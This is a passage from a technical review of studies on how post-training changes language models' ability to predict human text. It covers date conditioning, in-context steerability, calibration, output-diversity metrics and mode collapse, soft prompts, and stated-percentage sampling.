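A date label should change both how a model writes and which facts it treats as current. The best evidence concerns facts and is now old. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions whose answers changed repeatedly between 2000 and 2023. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer for each year. Without a date in the prompt, the Llama 2 70B base model scored highest against the 2019 answers, although its training data ran to September 2022.

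Zhao and colleagues then added "as of year 2021" or "as of year 2022" to the questions, along with five example questions answered correctly for that year. The table gives the base model's scores against the answers for both years.

| Prompt | Score on 2021 answers | Score on 2022 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No year | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| As of 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 |
| As of 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 |

This is close to the test with two labels. Under the 2021 prompt, the model's answers fit 2021 better by 6.2 points, and under the 2022 prompt they fit 2022 better by 3.5. The model clearly responded to the year, even though the two years are adjacent, but it didn't respond fully. With the 2022 prompt, its average score against whichever year fit each answer best was 54.1, about twice its score for 2022, so it often gave answers that had been right in some other year. The prompts changed the examples along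 with the year, so we can't tell from these figures how much the year alone contributed.

The main results include two post-trained models, ChatGPT and Tülu 2 70B, but only without a year in the prompt. Tülu 2, which comes from the same Llama 2 base model, scored slightly below the base model for both years (19.1 and 16.2), but these scores are weak evidence about whether it would have responded to a date. No later study seems to compare base and post-trained models on their response to a stated year, and Hubinger and colleagues' trials with dated newspaper articles used only fine-tuned models.

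Fine-tuning can also give a model a default date. When Zhao and colleagues trained the base model on answers that were correct in 2022, without mentioning the year, its score for 2022 rose to 27.9, about the same as with the prompt. This can also happen by accident. Training on NaturalQuestions, an ordinary question-answering dataset, moved the model towards 2017, probably because much of the dataset reflects information from around then. Post-training could shift a model's default date in the same way. This would do little harm to a conditionable model, since a date in the prompt would override the default. Testing whether it does would require giving the post-trained models the prompts that Zhao and colleagues gave the base model.

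A model might name the right prime minister for 1950 and still write in the style of 2020, so writing as of a date needs a separate test. One could score newly digitised documents under true and false dates, but nobody seems to have done this for both a base model and its post-trained version.

### Examples of a new source

Many sources have no name that a model could recognise. A user who wants a model to predict their taste in films, for instance, has to supply examples. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. The first is to elicit a skill that the model already has. Three pairs of English and French sentences show a base model that a translation should come next, but they don't teach it French. The second is to steer the model towards a source it has never encountered, such as one person's preferences. The paper calls a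 model's capacity to be steered this way in-context steerability.

In the second case, a model has to begin with many possible sources in mind and use the examples to decide between them. Write s for a possible source, D for the examples and y for the next answer. A good prediction is then

q(y | D) = Σₛ q(y | s) q(s | D)

The examples should change q(s | D), the weight on each possible source. Suppose half of all people choose tea 90 percent of the time and the other half choose coffee 90 percent of the time. Before seeing any choices, a good predictor gives each drink a probability of 50 percent. After seeing one person choose coffee twice, it should give coffee a probability of 89 percent for that person's next choice.

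Sorensen and colleagues built the Spectrum Suite to test this ability and a training method to improve it. The suite has more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many tasks consist of one person's survey answers, judgements or preferences, while others contain random draws from a distribution or sets of similar texts. The prompt gives a short task description and a series of examples within 1,024 tokens, and the model predicts each answer from the ones before it.

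They compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each instruct model they tried three prompt formats, two of them in chat style, and reported the best, so an awkward format is unlikely to have caused the results.

On tasks with a fixed set of answers, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what preference tuning trains for. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, also with examples in the prompt, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons, fell in 2 and didn't change significantly in 13. Each set of counts adds up to one less than its stated total.

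The loss results were more one-sided. With fixed answers, instruction tuning raised the loss in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it raised the loss in 11 of 25 comparisons, lowered it in 3 and made no significant difference in 11. With free-text answers, it raised the loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and lowered it in 2. One of the free-text tasks gives a model a person's earlier text and has it predict their next text. On that task, the loss rose from 164 to 203 for Gemma, from 168 to 210 for Qwen and from 167 to 176 for Llama. This is the closest the evidence comes to an author test that compares a base model with its post-trained version on real text.

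Much of the increase looks like overconfidence. On individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, instruction tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1 to 40.4 percent but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10. The typical (geometric mean) probability it gave to a person's real answer fell from about 22 percent to less than 2 percent. The pattern is even clearer in the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers and judge whether others follow the same rule. Instruction tuning raised Gemma's accuracy from 64.3 to 65.6 percent, but its loss also rose, from 0.705 to 1.80. Giving each of the two answers 50 percent would have produced a loss of 0.693.

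Overconfidence alone can't explain the drop in accuracy in 35 comparisons, but that drop doesn't establish that the instruct models respond less to examples. Sorensen and colleagues averaged the scores over different numbers of examples, so a model that started with worse predictions but improved just as much with each added example would also have a lower average score. One could separate these effects by replacing a person's examples with someone else's and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

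The ordinary tests have a related weakness as a control. An instruct model can often do these tasks without examples, so its good scores don't show that it used the examples it was given. The contrast between the two sets of tasks is consistent with a loss of steerability, but a model that ignored the examples in both sets could produce the same contrast.

### Calibration and three explanations

Sorensen and colleagues also measured calibration on five datasets held out from their own method's training. They sorted predictions into ten bins by probability, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The resulting error is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. The table gives the base model's error first, then the instruct model's.

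| Data | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas (individual opinions) | 0.069 → 0.239 | 0.050 → 0.198 | 0.084 → 0.055 |
| World Values Survey | 0.015 → 0.223 | 0.020 → 0.191 | 0.012 → 0.024 |
| Number Game | 0.029 → 0.163 | 0.026 → 0.108 | 0.024 → 0.017 |
| Chatbot preferences | 0.041 → 0.194 | 0.046 → 0.189 | 0.075 → 0.049 |
| Flights | 0.040 → 0.271 | 0.035 → 0.228 | 0.070 → 0.038 |

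Gemma and Qwen became worse calibrated on all five sets, while Llama's calibration improved on four. Turning a model into an assistant therefore doesn't always make it poorly calibrated on a new source. Llama's accuracy still fell on three sets, including one where its calibration improved markedly, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model uses the examples well.

Prompts with descriptions but no examples gave similar results. On seven datasets, Sorensen and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model's answers and the target distribution. Instruction tuning raised it in 20 of 21 comparisons, such as from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma on GlobalOpinionQA. The exception was Llama on random draws from an urn, where it fell from 0.124 to 0.086, although the paper describes the increase as universal. All these figures use probabilities rescaled so that the permitted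 answers add up to one. This helped the base models, which typically gave about half their probability to other text.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the decline in steerability, and leave the testing to others:

- Instruction tuning may give a model such strong expectations that even examples hardly change them.
- Training may concentrate too heavily on tasks with a single correct answer.
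- Developers may have overfitted their models to particular benchmarks.

All three explanations could be true, because strong expectations describe the state of the trained model and the other two explanations describe how training produced it. Llama 3.1, the oldest of the three model families, was damaged least, which fits the idea that heavier post-training does more damage. But the families differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence. A better test would compare versions of one model saved before and after training on problems with a single correct answer.

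If strong expectations are the whole problem, the gap between instruct and base models should shrink as examples accumulate. In the tea and coffee case, suppose a model starts out 99 percent sure that everyone is a tea drinker. After two choices of coffee, it still gives coffee a probability of only 46 percent, compared with the 89 percent that a good predictor would give. After a third, it gives coffee 80 percent. The World Values Survey task allows up to 21 examples and the Number Game up to 25, enough to plot the loss against the number of examples for both versions of each model. If the gap stayed the same size, that would mean the instruct models have trouble learning from the examples, however many they receive.

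## The case for measuring output diversity

Measuring output diversity requires only the model, whereas all the tests so far also need text, answers or choices from people. A researcher submits one prompt many times, collects the responses and measures how much they differ. This works even on closed models whose developers hide the token probabilities.

Supporters of measuring output diversity argue that a predictor has to cover the whole range of plausible continuations. A model that writes nearly the same story every time doesn't do this, however good the story is. Sampling can also reveal narrowing in a model's own writing that doesn't show up in its loss on human text.

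### The dispute over mode collapse

An extreme loss of variety is known as mode collapse. The term comes from image generation, where a network may generate only a few of the kinds of picture in its training data. In 2022, users applied the term to text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned OpenAI model. When they asked it whether bugs are real, it almost always replied that the question had no single answer, often with a probability above 99 percent for each token. The base model, davinci, gave varied replies. When asked for a random number up to 100, davinci gave the numbers fairly even probabilities, with 42 slightly more likely. The fine-tuned model's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of 10 to 70 percent depending on the prompt.

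Simple overconfidence didn't seem to explain the collapse. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it departed from the stock answer. When users rewrote part of a response and let the model continue, it often returned to the same final sentence, word for word. But the collapse depended on the context. When the prompt imitated a Python session, the model produced fairly evenly distributed random numbers.

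The first reports blamed RLHF for the loss of diversity. It later emerged that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 without RLHF, by fine-tuning it on highly rated responses, which is closer to SFT. In 2023, other researchers tested text-davinci-003, which had undergone RLHF, and found that it did not collapse onto 97 when asked for a random number. Across several such prompts, its entropy wasn't consistently lower than the base model's. They argued that RLHF should reduce entropy no more than other fine-tuning does, because its KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

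Critics objected that the entropy of a single token is weak evidence about repetition in whole responses. They cited an anecdote about an OpenAI model that had been trained too hard to write positive text and ended every story with a wedding party. Such a model could have many options for each word and still end every story the same way. They also found that text-davinci-003 kept writing the same cheerful kind of verse, while text-davinci-002 could vary its subjects and forms.

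The argument from the KL penalty has weaknesses too. Its proponents conceded that the limit on entropy might be too loose to matter in practice. And because developers usually apply RLHF after SFT, the penalty keeps the model close to one that may already have lost variety. The exchange showed that mode collapse doesn't require RLHF, but not whether RLHF makes it worse, because nobody outside OpenAI could compare one model before and after each stage of training.

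### What the metrics detect

Researchers have since moved from measuring single tokens to whole responses. They compute each metric on the K responses to one prompt, then average the results over many prompts.

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measures variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n tokens. EAD counts the different n-grams in all the responses together and divides by the number that random draws would be expected to produce:

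EAD = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ))

Here, U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number of n-grams, and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is meant to correct for length. The final score is an average over n-gram lengths from one to five tokens.

Embedding distance measures variety of meaning. A network turns each response into a vector e, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and the metric is

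D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of responses

It is 0 when all the vectors are identical and close to 1 when the responses are unrelated.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into a count. It arranges the cosines in a K × K matrix, divides the matrix by K and finds the eigenvalues λ:

VS = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Suppose 16 responses express two unrelated ideas. If each idea appears eight times, the Vendi score is 2 and the average distance is 0.53. If one idea appears 15 times and the other once, the score falls to 1.26 and the distance to 0.13. Both metrics use the same embeddings, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

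Another metric measures contradiction. A classifier estimates the probability that one response implies another and the probability that it contradicts it, and the score is 1 minus the average of P(implies) − P(contradicts). A score near 0 means the responses imply each other, a score of 1 means they are logically unrelated, and a score above 1 means they tend to contradict each other.

These metrics can give conflicting results. "The bill will help farmers" and "Farmers stand to gain from the new law" use different words but mean almost the same thing. "The bill won't help farmers" shares most of its words with the first sentence, and an embedding may place the two close together because they have the same topic. The contradiction score, however, should separate them.

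None of these metrics measures the quality of a response. When a program can check answers, researchers can discard the wrong ones and measure the variety of the rest, which comes closest to counting distinct valid answers.

### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* provides the comparison that was missing in 2023. It uses 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after every stage. From one base model, they trained three lines:

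- The Think models reason before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed.
- The Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same kinds of stages, but their SFT data came from a wider range of sources.
- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

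The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, most of which had 500 prompts. The tasks covered summaries, code, reasoning, following instructions, stories and questions on which people's values differ. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. The table shows how much each stage changed the embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

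| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. By the Vendi score, 16 responses from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct responses, compared with about 1.8 after post-training.

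These results suggest that no single method is to blame. SFT caused most of the diversity loss in the Think line, while DPO reduced diversity far more in the Instruct line than in the Think line, perhaps because the Think models had little left to lose. The Instruct models' SFT started from the Think SFT model, not the base model, so training on broader data raised the diversity retained from 38 to 62 percent. The researchers conclude that the mix of training data matters as well as the method, and they suspect that learning from only two models narrowed the Think line. But the two lines also differ in whether the SFT data contained reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

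Reinforcement learning may have preserved diversity in the RL-Zero models largely because it changed them so little, which makes their 93 percent less impressive. They solved between 50 and 61 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think.

The sampling settings also matter. The researchers used a temperature of 0.6 for every model and discarded the least likely tokens, although the developers recommend a temperature of 1 for the base model. At 0.6, an 80/20 choice between two words becomes 91/9. The settings are fair in that they are the same for all models, but the samples don't come from the distribution that a predictor is supposed to get right.

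### Varied wording, similar meaning

Post-training reduced variety of meaning on every task but often increased variety of wording. In story writing, Think's EAD, which measures variety of wording, was 0.80, compared with 0.23 for the base model. Its embedding distance, which measures variety of meaning, was 0.20, compared with 0.54. Think's 16 stories had as much variety as 2.6 different stories would, while the base model's had as much as 6.9. Yet another language model, comparing the stories in pairs, chose Think's over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

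The rise in EAD may exaggerate the change in wording between responses. EAD pools all the text, so a base model that repeats itself within a story gets a low score even if its stories have nothing in common. Base models do sometimes repeat themselves like this, as Llama 3 8B did with "Deborah". EAD also rose only on some tasks. On GSM8K, for example, Think's EAD fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, the distance between the Think model's answers in embedding space was 78 percent smaller than the base model's. But the contradiction score only fell from 1.09 to 1.04, so Think's answers still tended to conflict. The Instruct model's score fell to 0.95. It was unclear whether Think was expressing different views or just being inconsistent.

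### Without the chain of thought

Reasoning before answering might reduce diversity, if a model works through several answers and always gives the best one. To test this, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that they answered without reasoning first. Accuracy fell by 18 percent on GSM8K and 32 percent on a set of geometry problems. The paper reports that diversity didn't recover on any task, and concludes that the loss is in the weights rather than the reasoning format.

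Its own figures for summaries contradict this. The table gives the embedding distance for the base model and the final Think model on the three summary tasks.

| Texts to summarise | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Without reasoning, the model regained 84 percent of the lost distance on Reddit posts and 69 percent on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The added variety may not be useful, because summary quality also fell sharply, and poor summaries can differ just by missing the point in different ways. On the other 12 tasks, the distance changed by less than 0.06 in either direction. The conclusion therefore holds for most tasks, but not all.

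### Removed errors and real narrowing

A model that stops making mistakes will also produce less varied answers. The researchers therefore measured the fall in diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all responses and over correct responses only. If the fall among correct responses is nearly as large as the overall fall, most of the lost variety came from correct answers rather than errors.

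On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, 83 percent of the loss of diversity remained among correct responses. The share was between 57 and 64 percent on the mathematics tasks and 38 percent on MBPP, a set of programming problems. It was less than 10 percent on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, so post-training there mostly removed failed programs.

However, embeddings may miss differences between programs. The researchers also compared the structure of correct programs and found an average difference of 0.53 for Think on HumanEval, compared with 0.89 for the base model on MBPP. This suggests more real narrowing in code than the embeddings detect, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different benchmarks.

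On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, and these correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7, which means they were about as varied as 1.7 completely different answers. The post-trained models' correct answers scored between 1.3 and 1.6, even though Think got about 15 right. More answers leave more room for variety, so the real difference in diversity is probably larger than the difference in scores.

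An assistant improves when it makes fewer errors, but a predictor also has to reproduce people's errors. Even the diversity lost on HumanEval through the removal of failed programs could matter if the aim were to predict what novice programmers write. Separating out this part of the loss shows how much variety post-training removed for the sake of accuracy, but not how much of it a predictor should have kept.

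### Base and instruct models on TruthfulQA

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen3 14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Each model answered each question ten times at temperature 1. Liu put two answers in the same cluster if they shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. The base model's answers formed 9.26 clusters per question on average, and the instruct model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1 percent of questions for the base model and 28.5 percent for the instruct model.

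Much of this gap depends on the length of the answers. Liu cut them off at 40 tokens, and short answers to the same question tend to share more of their letters. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens increased the instruct model's average from 3.02 clusters to 8.30. It still gave a single cluster on 8 percent of those questions, compared with about 0 percent for the base model. This metric can also miss repetition in longer answers, because they have more room to phrase the same point differently. Using embeddings instead of letter pairs raised the instruct model's share of single-cluster questions on the full set of 790 from 40 to 79 percent.

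The size of the effect varied greatly between models. Liu followed two other models through their training:

| Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO and RLVR) | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse, because the share of questions for which Zephyr's answers formed a single cluster rose from 1.5 to 4 percent during DPO. But the average number of clusters fell by about the same amount during SFT (0.65) and DPO (0.62). In Tülu 3, the count rose again after SFT, and the final model didn't differ significantly from the base model. Together with Olmo 3, these results suggest that the details of training matter more than which method is used.

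One of Liu's examples shows why a single cluster is hard to interpret. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the instruct model answered all ten times that they pass through the body harmlessly. We want that answer from an assistant, but if the task were to predict what members of the public would say, some answers should probably have repeated the myth.

### Similarity across models

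If different models all give the same answers, switching between them won't restore the missing variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested for this similarity using 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They drew 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models and measured similarity as the cosine between embeddings. Within a single model, the average similarity of responses to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair, with DeepSeek-V3 and one of the Qwen models reaching 0.82. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a self-help page, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

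In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked the models to write a metaphor about time. They plotted the responses in two dimensions and saw two main groups, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each response compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of responses. The weaver appeared in 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the original study's responses, the river's share was 90.2 percent and weaving's was 3.3 percent. The two groups in the plot were therefore misleading, but the labels show hardly more variety. The new responses that settled on one metaphor were only as varied as if they had been split evenly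 among 1.86 comparisons. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects tested, so it isn't a typical example.

A more basic problem with the similarity scores is that two answers to the same request share a topic and probably a format, so they will score much higher than answers to unrelated requests even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues compare their scores with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, though they describe this as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of responses that had the same prompt but different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32 percent of pairs above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction, but much of the raw similarity comes from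 answering the same request.

Similarity between models isn't a fault in itself, either. Two perfect predictors would have the same distribution, so a response from one would be as similar to the other's responses as to another of its own. Whether that similarity was too high would depend on how similar people's responses are to each other, and neither study collected responses from people.

### Diversity has no human target

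The main objection to using diversity as a measure of prediction is that it doesn't compare the model with people. Suppose again that people write "tea" 60 percent of the time and "coffee" 40 percent. One can measure a model's diversity as the chance that two of its samples differ, 1 − Σ p², where p is the model's probability for each word.

| Source | Tea | Coffee | Chance that two samples differ |
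|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| Overconfident model | 98% | 2% | 4% |
| Reversed model | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Evenly split model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model that writes random words | 0% | 0% | nearly 100% |

The diversity measure detects the overconfident model, but the reversed model scores the same as people and the random model scores highest. A model must match people's diversity to be a predictor, but that alone is not enough.

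Real models show the same problem. One RL-Zero model, trained to follow instructions, had an embedding distance of 0.491 on CRUXEval, about twice the base model's 0.239. CRUXEval tests whether a model understands what a program does. Each problem has a definite answer, so that much extra variety is unlikely to mean better prediction.

A narrow distribution may also be correct. If the context determines what comes next, a good predictor's samples should all agree. An assistant has further reasons to be consistent. If it is 80 percent sure that a claim is true, answering "probably" every time is more helpful than answering "yes" in 80 percent of conversations and "no" in the rest.

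The usual answer to the objection is to treat the base model as a stand-in for people, since it is trained to match the distribution of human text. Some evidence supports this. On GSM8K, taking the most common of the base model's 16 answers raised its accuracy by 24 percentage points. Its correct answers agreed with each other more often than its wrong ones did, so the variety was not just noise. But base models also repeat themselves and wander off the subject, and the wandering raises their diversity scores. A post-trained model that lost only these faults would therefore appear to have become a worse predictor.

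A better test would collect many people's responses to each prompt, perhaps from writing competitions and online forums, and compare their variety with that of the model's responses. Researchers could also add details to a prompt one at a time, such as the writer's age, the genre and the opening sentence, and check whether the variety of the model's responses shrinks by as much as the variety of people's. A model that outputs noise would fail this second test because its responses would stay equally varied whatever the context. A collapsed model would also fail, because its responses would have almost no variety even before the details were added.

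## Whether the predictor is lost or only harder to reach

When a post-trained model is worse than its base model at predicting people, post-training may have overwritten the information the base model used, in which case no prompt can bring it back. Alternatively, the weights may still hold the information, but the prompt did not elicit it. Researchers could then turn an assistant back into a predictor even when its developer never released the base model.

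A researcher can't tell from failed prompts whether the predictor is lost or only harder to reach, however many they try, because a better prompt might exist. A prompt that works is more informative, so it makes sense to have a computer search for the best one.

### Soft prompts

A model replaces every token it reads with a fixed list of numbers, the token's embedding. An ordinary prompt can only use the embeddings of tokens in the model's vocabulary. A soft prompt is a series of embeddings that can take any values, most of which correspond to no word. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses them to measure how far a model is from a given behaviour:

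1. Insert n soft embeddings into the model's input.
2. Run the model on a text and compute the loss for the desired behaviour.
3. Calculate how a small change to each number in the soft embeddings would affect the loss, and adjust the numbers to lower it. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat this with many texts, then measure the loss on texts that played no part in the search.

Write L(n) for the loss with the best soft prompt of length n, and T for the loss one hopes to reach. The conditional distance is then

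C = min { n : L(n) ≤ T }

Most behaviours have no obvious T, so Nordby mainly looks for the prompt length beyond which adding more hardly helps. Small models needed four soft embeddings to repeat a one-token string almost perfectly, but one of these models was still improving slightly at chess at 1,024 embeddings.

Nordby tested whether a prompt could undo post-training, using TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and its chat version. The desired behaviour was next-token prediction on web text. The table gives the loss for each length of soft prompt.

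| Soft embeddings | Base model | Chat model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 0.0245 |
| 1 | 2.3423 | 2.3535 | 0.0112 |
| 4 | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 0.0155 |
| 16 | 2.2863 | 2.2958 | 0.0095 |
| 64 | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 0.0087 |

With 16 soft embeddings, the chat model had a lower loss than the base model without a prompt. But the soft prompt helped the base model too, so this doesn't show that the chat model had recovered everything. Nordby thinks the soft prompt adapted both models to web text that differed a little from TinyLlama's original training data. A fair comparison gives both models a prompt of the same length, and on that basis 16 soft embeddings closed 61 percent of the gap and 64 embeddings closed 64 percent.

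The rest of the gap could be real damage or a failure of the search. Nordby lacked the computing power to train most of the soft prompts fully, and a single soft embedding made both models worse, which suggests that the search was far from perfect. Each length also has only one result, so nobody knows how much these small differences would vary if the search were repeated.

A more serious limitation is that TinyLlama had lost little predictive ability. Its gap of 0.0245 means the chat model's perplexity was only 2.5 percent higher than the base model's. Kang and colleagues' figures for Reddit threads imply a gap of 0.56 for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 times as large, and 1.87 for Qwen3 14B. The TinyLlama result therefore shows that a prompt can undo most of the damage when the damage is slight. No published study seems to have tried the method on a badly damaged model.

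A lower loss also doesn't prove that the model already had the whole ability. In the chess experiment, 512 soft embeddings cut a small model's loss from 2.99 to 0.994, but even the best model struggled to write valid moves. Nordby suggests that the soft prompt combined bits of machinery that improved superficial features such as the format of the moves. A soft prompt of 64 embeddings contains over 100,000 adjustable numbers, so it can carry a fair amount of information about the target text. Giving the base model an equally long prompt partly controls for this.

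The soft prompt didn't remove all of the chat model's habits either. The model still switched to dialogue much more often than the base model did. The web text contained few formatted dialogues, so the search put little pressure on that habit.

### Retraining

The main evidence that the predictor is lost comes from *Predicting vs. Acting*. Li and colleagues considered the possibility that RLHF models still held the information but no longer used it in their final layers, in which case a little more training might restore their ability to predict text. They trained both the base and the RLHF models to predict the next token, as in pretraining, on the training portion of each corpus in their perplexity tests. The RLHF models still predicted worse than their base models, even on conversations with chat assistants. Li and colleagues conclude only that recovering the ability isn't trivial.

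They don't report how long they trained the models, which makes the result hard to interpret. Both models improve during such training, and the base model starts ahead, so after a short run it would probably still be ahead even if the RLHF model were catching up fast. We would need to see how the gap changed during training. Similarly, Suh and colleagues' survey training improved Llama 2 7B Chat but still left it behind the base model on the General Social Survey.

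Li and colleagues also trained a linear predictor on the internal activity of Llama 2 7B and its RLHF version to see how well it could forecast the next few tokens. It predicted the RLHF model's text from the base model's activity better than it predicted the base model's text from the RLHF model's activity. They take this as a sign that the RLHF model contains only part of the base model's information. But RLHF text is more repetitive, so it is easier for any model to predict. A fairer test would compare how well each model's activity predicts the same human text.

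Soft prompts and retraining answer different questions, because a soft prompt leaves the weights alone and retraining changes them.

| Method | If the gap closes | If the gap remains |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | The weights still held what was needed, and some input could reach it. | The information may be gone or beyond the reach of any input, or the search may have failed. |
| Retraining on the target text | The model may have had the information all along or learned it again. | The damage is hard to undo, at least with that much training. |

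The two results are therefore compatible. TinyLlama's weights evidently still held most of what its chat training had hidden. The Llama 2 and OLMo models may have been damaged more deeply, or may just have needed longer training.

Retraining would be more informative if researchers trained the model on one kind of text and tested it on another. Brief training on news can't teach a model how people write recipes. If such training brought the loss on recipes down to the base model's level, the model must have retained that knowledge.

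### Stated percentages and token probabilities

Another way to look for a hidden predictor is to change how one reads the distribution from the model. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of doing this with survey questions:

- They read the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and so on as its next token.
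- They had the model write a sequence of 30 answers, as if 30 members of the group had replied.
- They asked the model to state what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

The first test used a biased coin whose probability of heads was given in the prompt. The model did not have to estimate that probability, but its token probabilities for heads and tails were still badly wrong. The percentages it stated and the sequences of 30 flips it generated were much closer.

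The surveys gave similar results. The table shows the average total variation distance from people's answers, so lower is better. A uniform guess scored 0.363. The last column gives the token probabilities after a temperature change.

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 | Token probabilities | After temperature change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
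| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

These models are old, but the effect is large. Each model did worse than a uniform guess when scored on its token probabilities, and clearly better when scored on its stated percentages. Hu and colleagues also found that stated percentages did consistently better for post-trained models, so they used them for those models in SimBench. If they had used token probabilities for both base and post-trained models, the post-trained models would have scored lower.

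For the two OpenAI models, most of the difference was overconfidence, since changing the temperature removed 86 percent of it for GPT-4 and 97 percent for GPT-3.5. It removed only 10 percent for Llama 3, but the temperature used for that model was evidently far from the best one for these questions, because a high enough temperature turns any distribution into a uniform guess, which would have scored 0.363.

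Meister and colleagues call the difference between the sequences and the stated percentages the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". For Anthropic's Opus, the sequences were 44 percent further from the true distribution than the stated percentages were. Part of this comes from the small number of answers, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. It would be fairer to compare the sequences with 30 answers drawn at random from the model's stated percentages.

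Flatness may also explain part of the advantage of stated percentages. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, tested three newer instruct models on the World Values Survey. On their scale, people's answers had an average entropy of 0.766. The models' stated percentages were slightly flatter, at 0.83 to 0.87, while their token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. But the two methods identified people's most common answer about equally well. Stated percentages did slightly better for Qwen2.5 72B and OLMo 3.1 32B, and token probabilities did slightly better for Llama 3.1 70B.

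A flat distribution can match a divided population even if the model has learned nothing about that population. When Liu and colleagues gave OLMo no country to imitate and compared its stated percentages with the answers from 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers were nearly uniform. Flatness can't fully explain how well stated percentages do, because those in the table above beat a uniform guess. The models therefore contain some information about people's opinions that their token probabilities reflect poorly.

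### Verbalized Sampling

The same approach must be adapted for open-ended text, because nobody can list every possible story with its percentage. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for several responses at once, each with a probability. A model may repeat the same joke when asked five separate times for one about coffee, but it writes five different jokes when asked for five with their probabilities.

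They trace the repetition to the people who rate responses. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, so the reward for a response y to a prompt x contains a bonus for being typical:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

Here, r_true is the real usefulness of the response, π₀ is the base model and α is the strength of the preference. The best policy under the usual KL penalty of strength β is then

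π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

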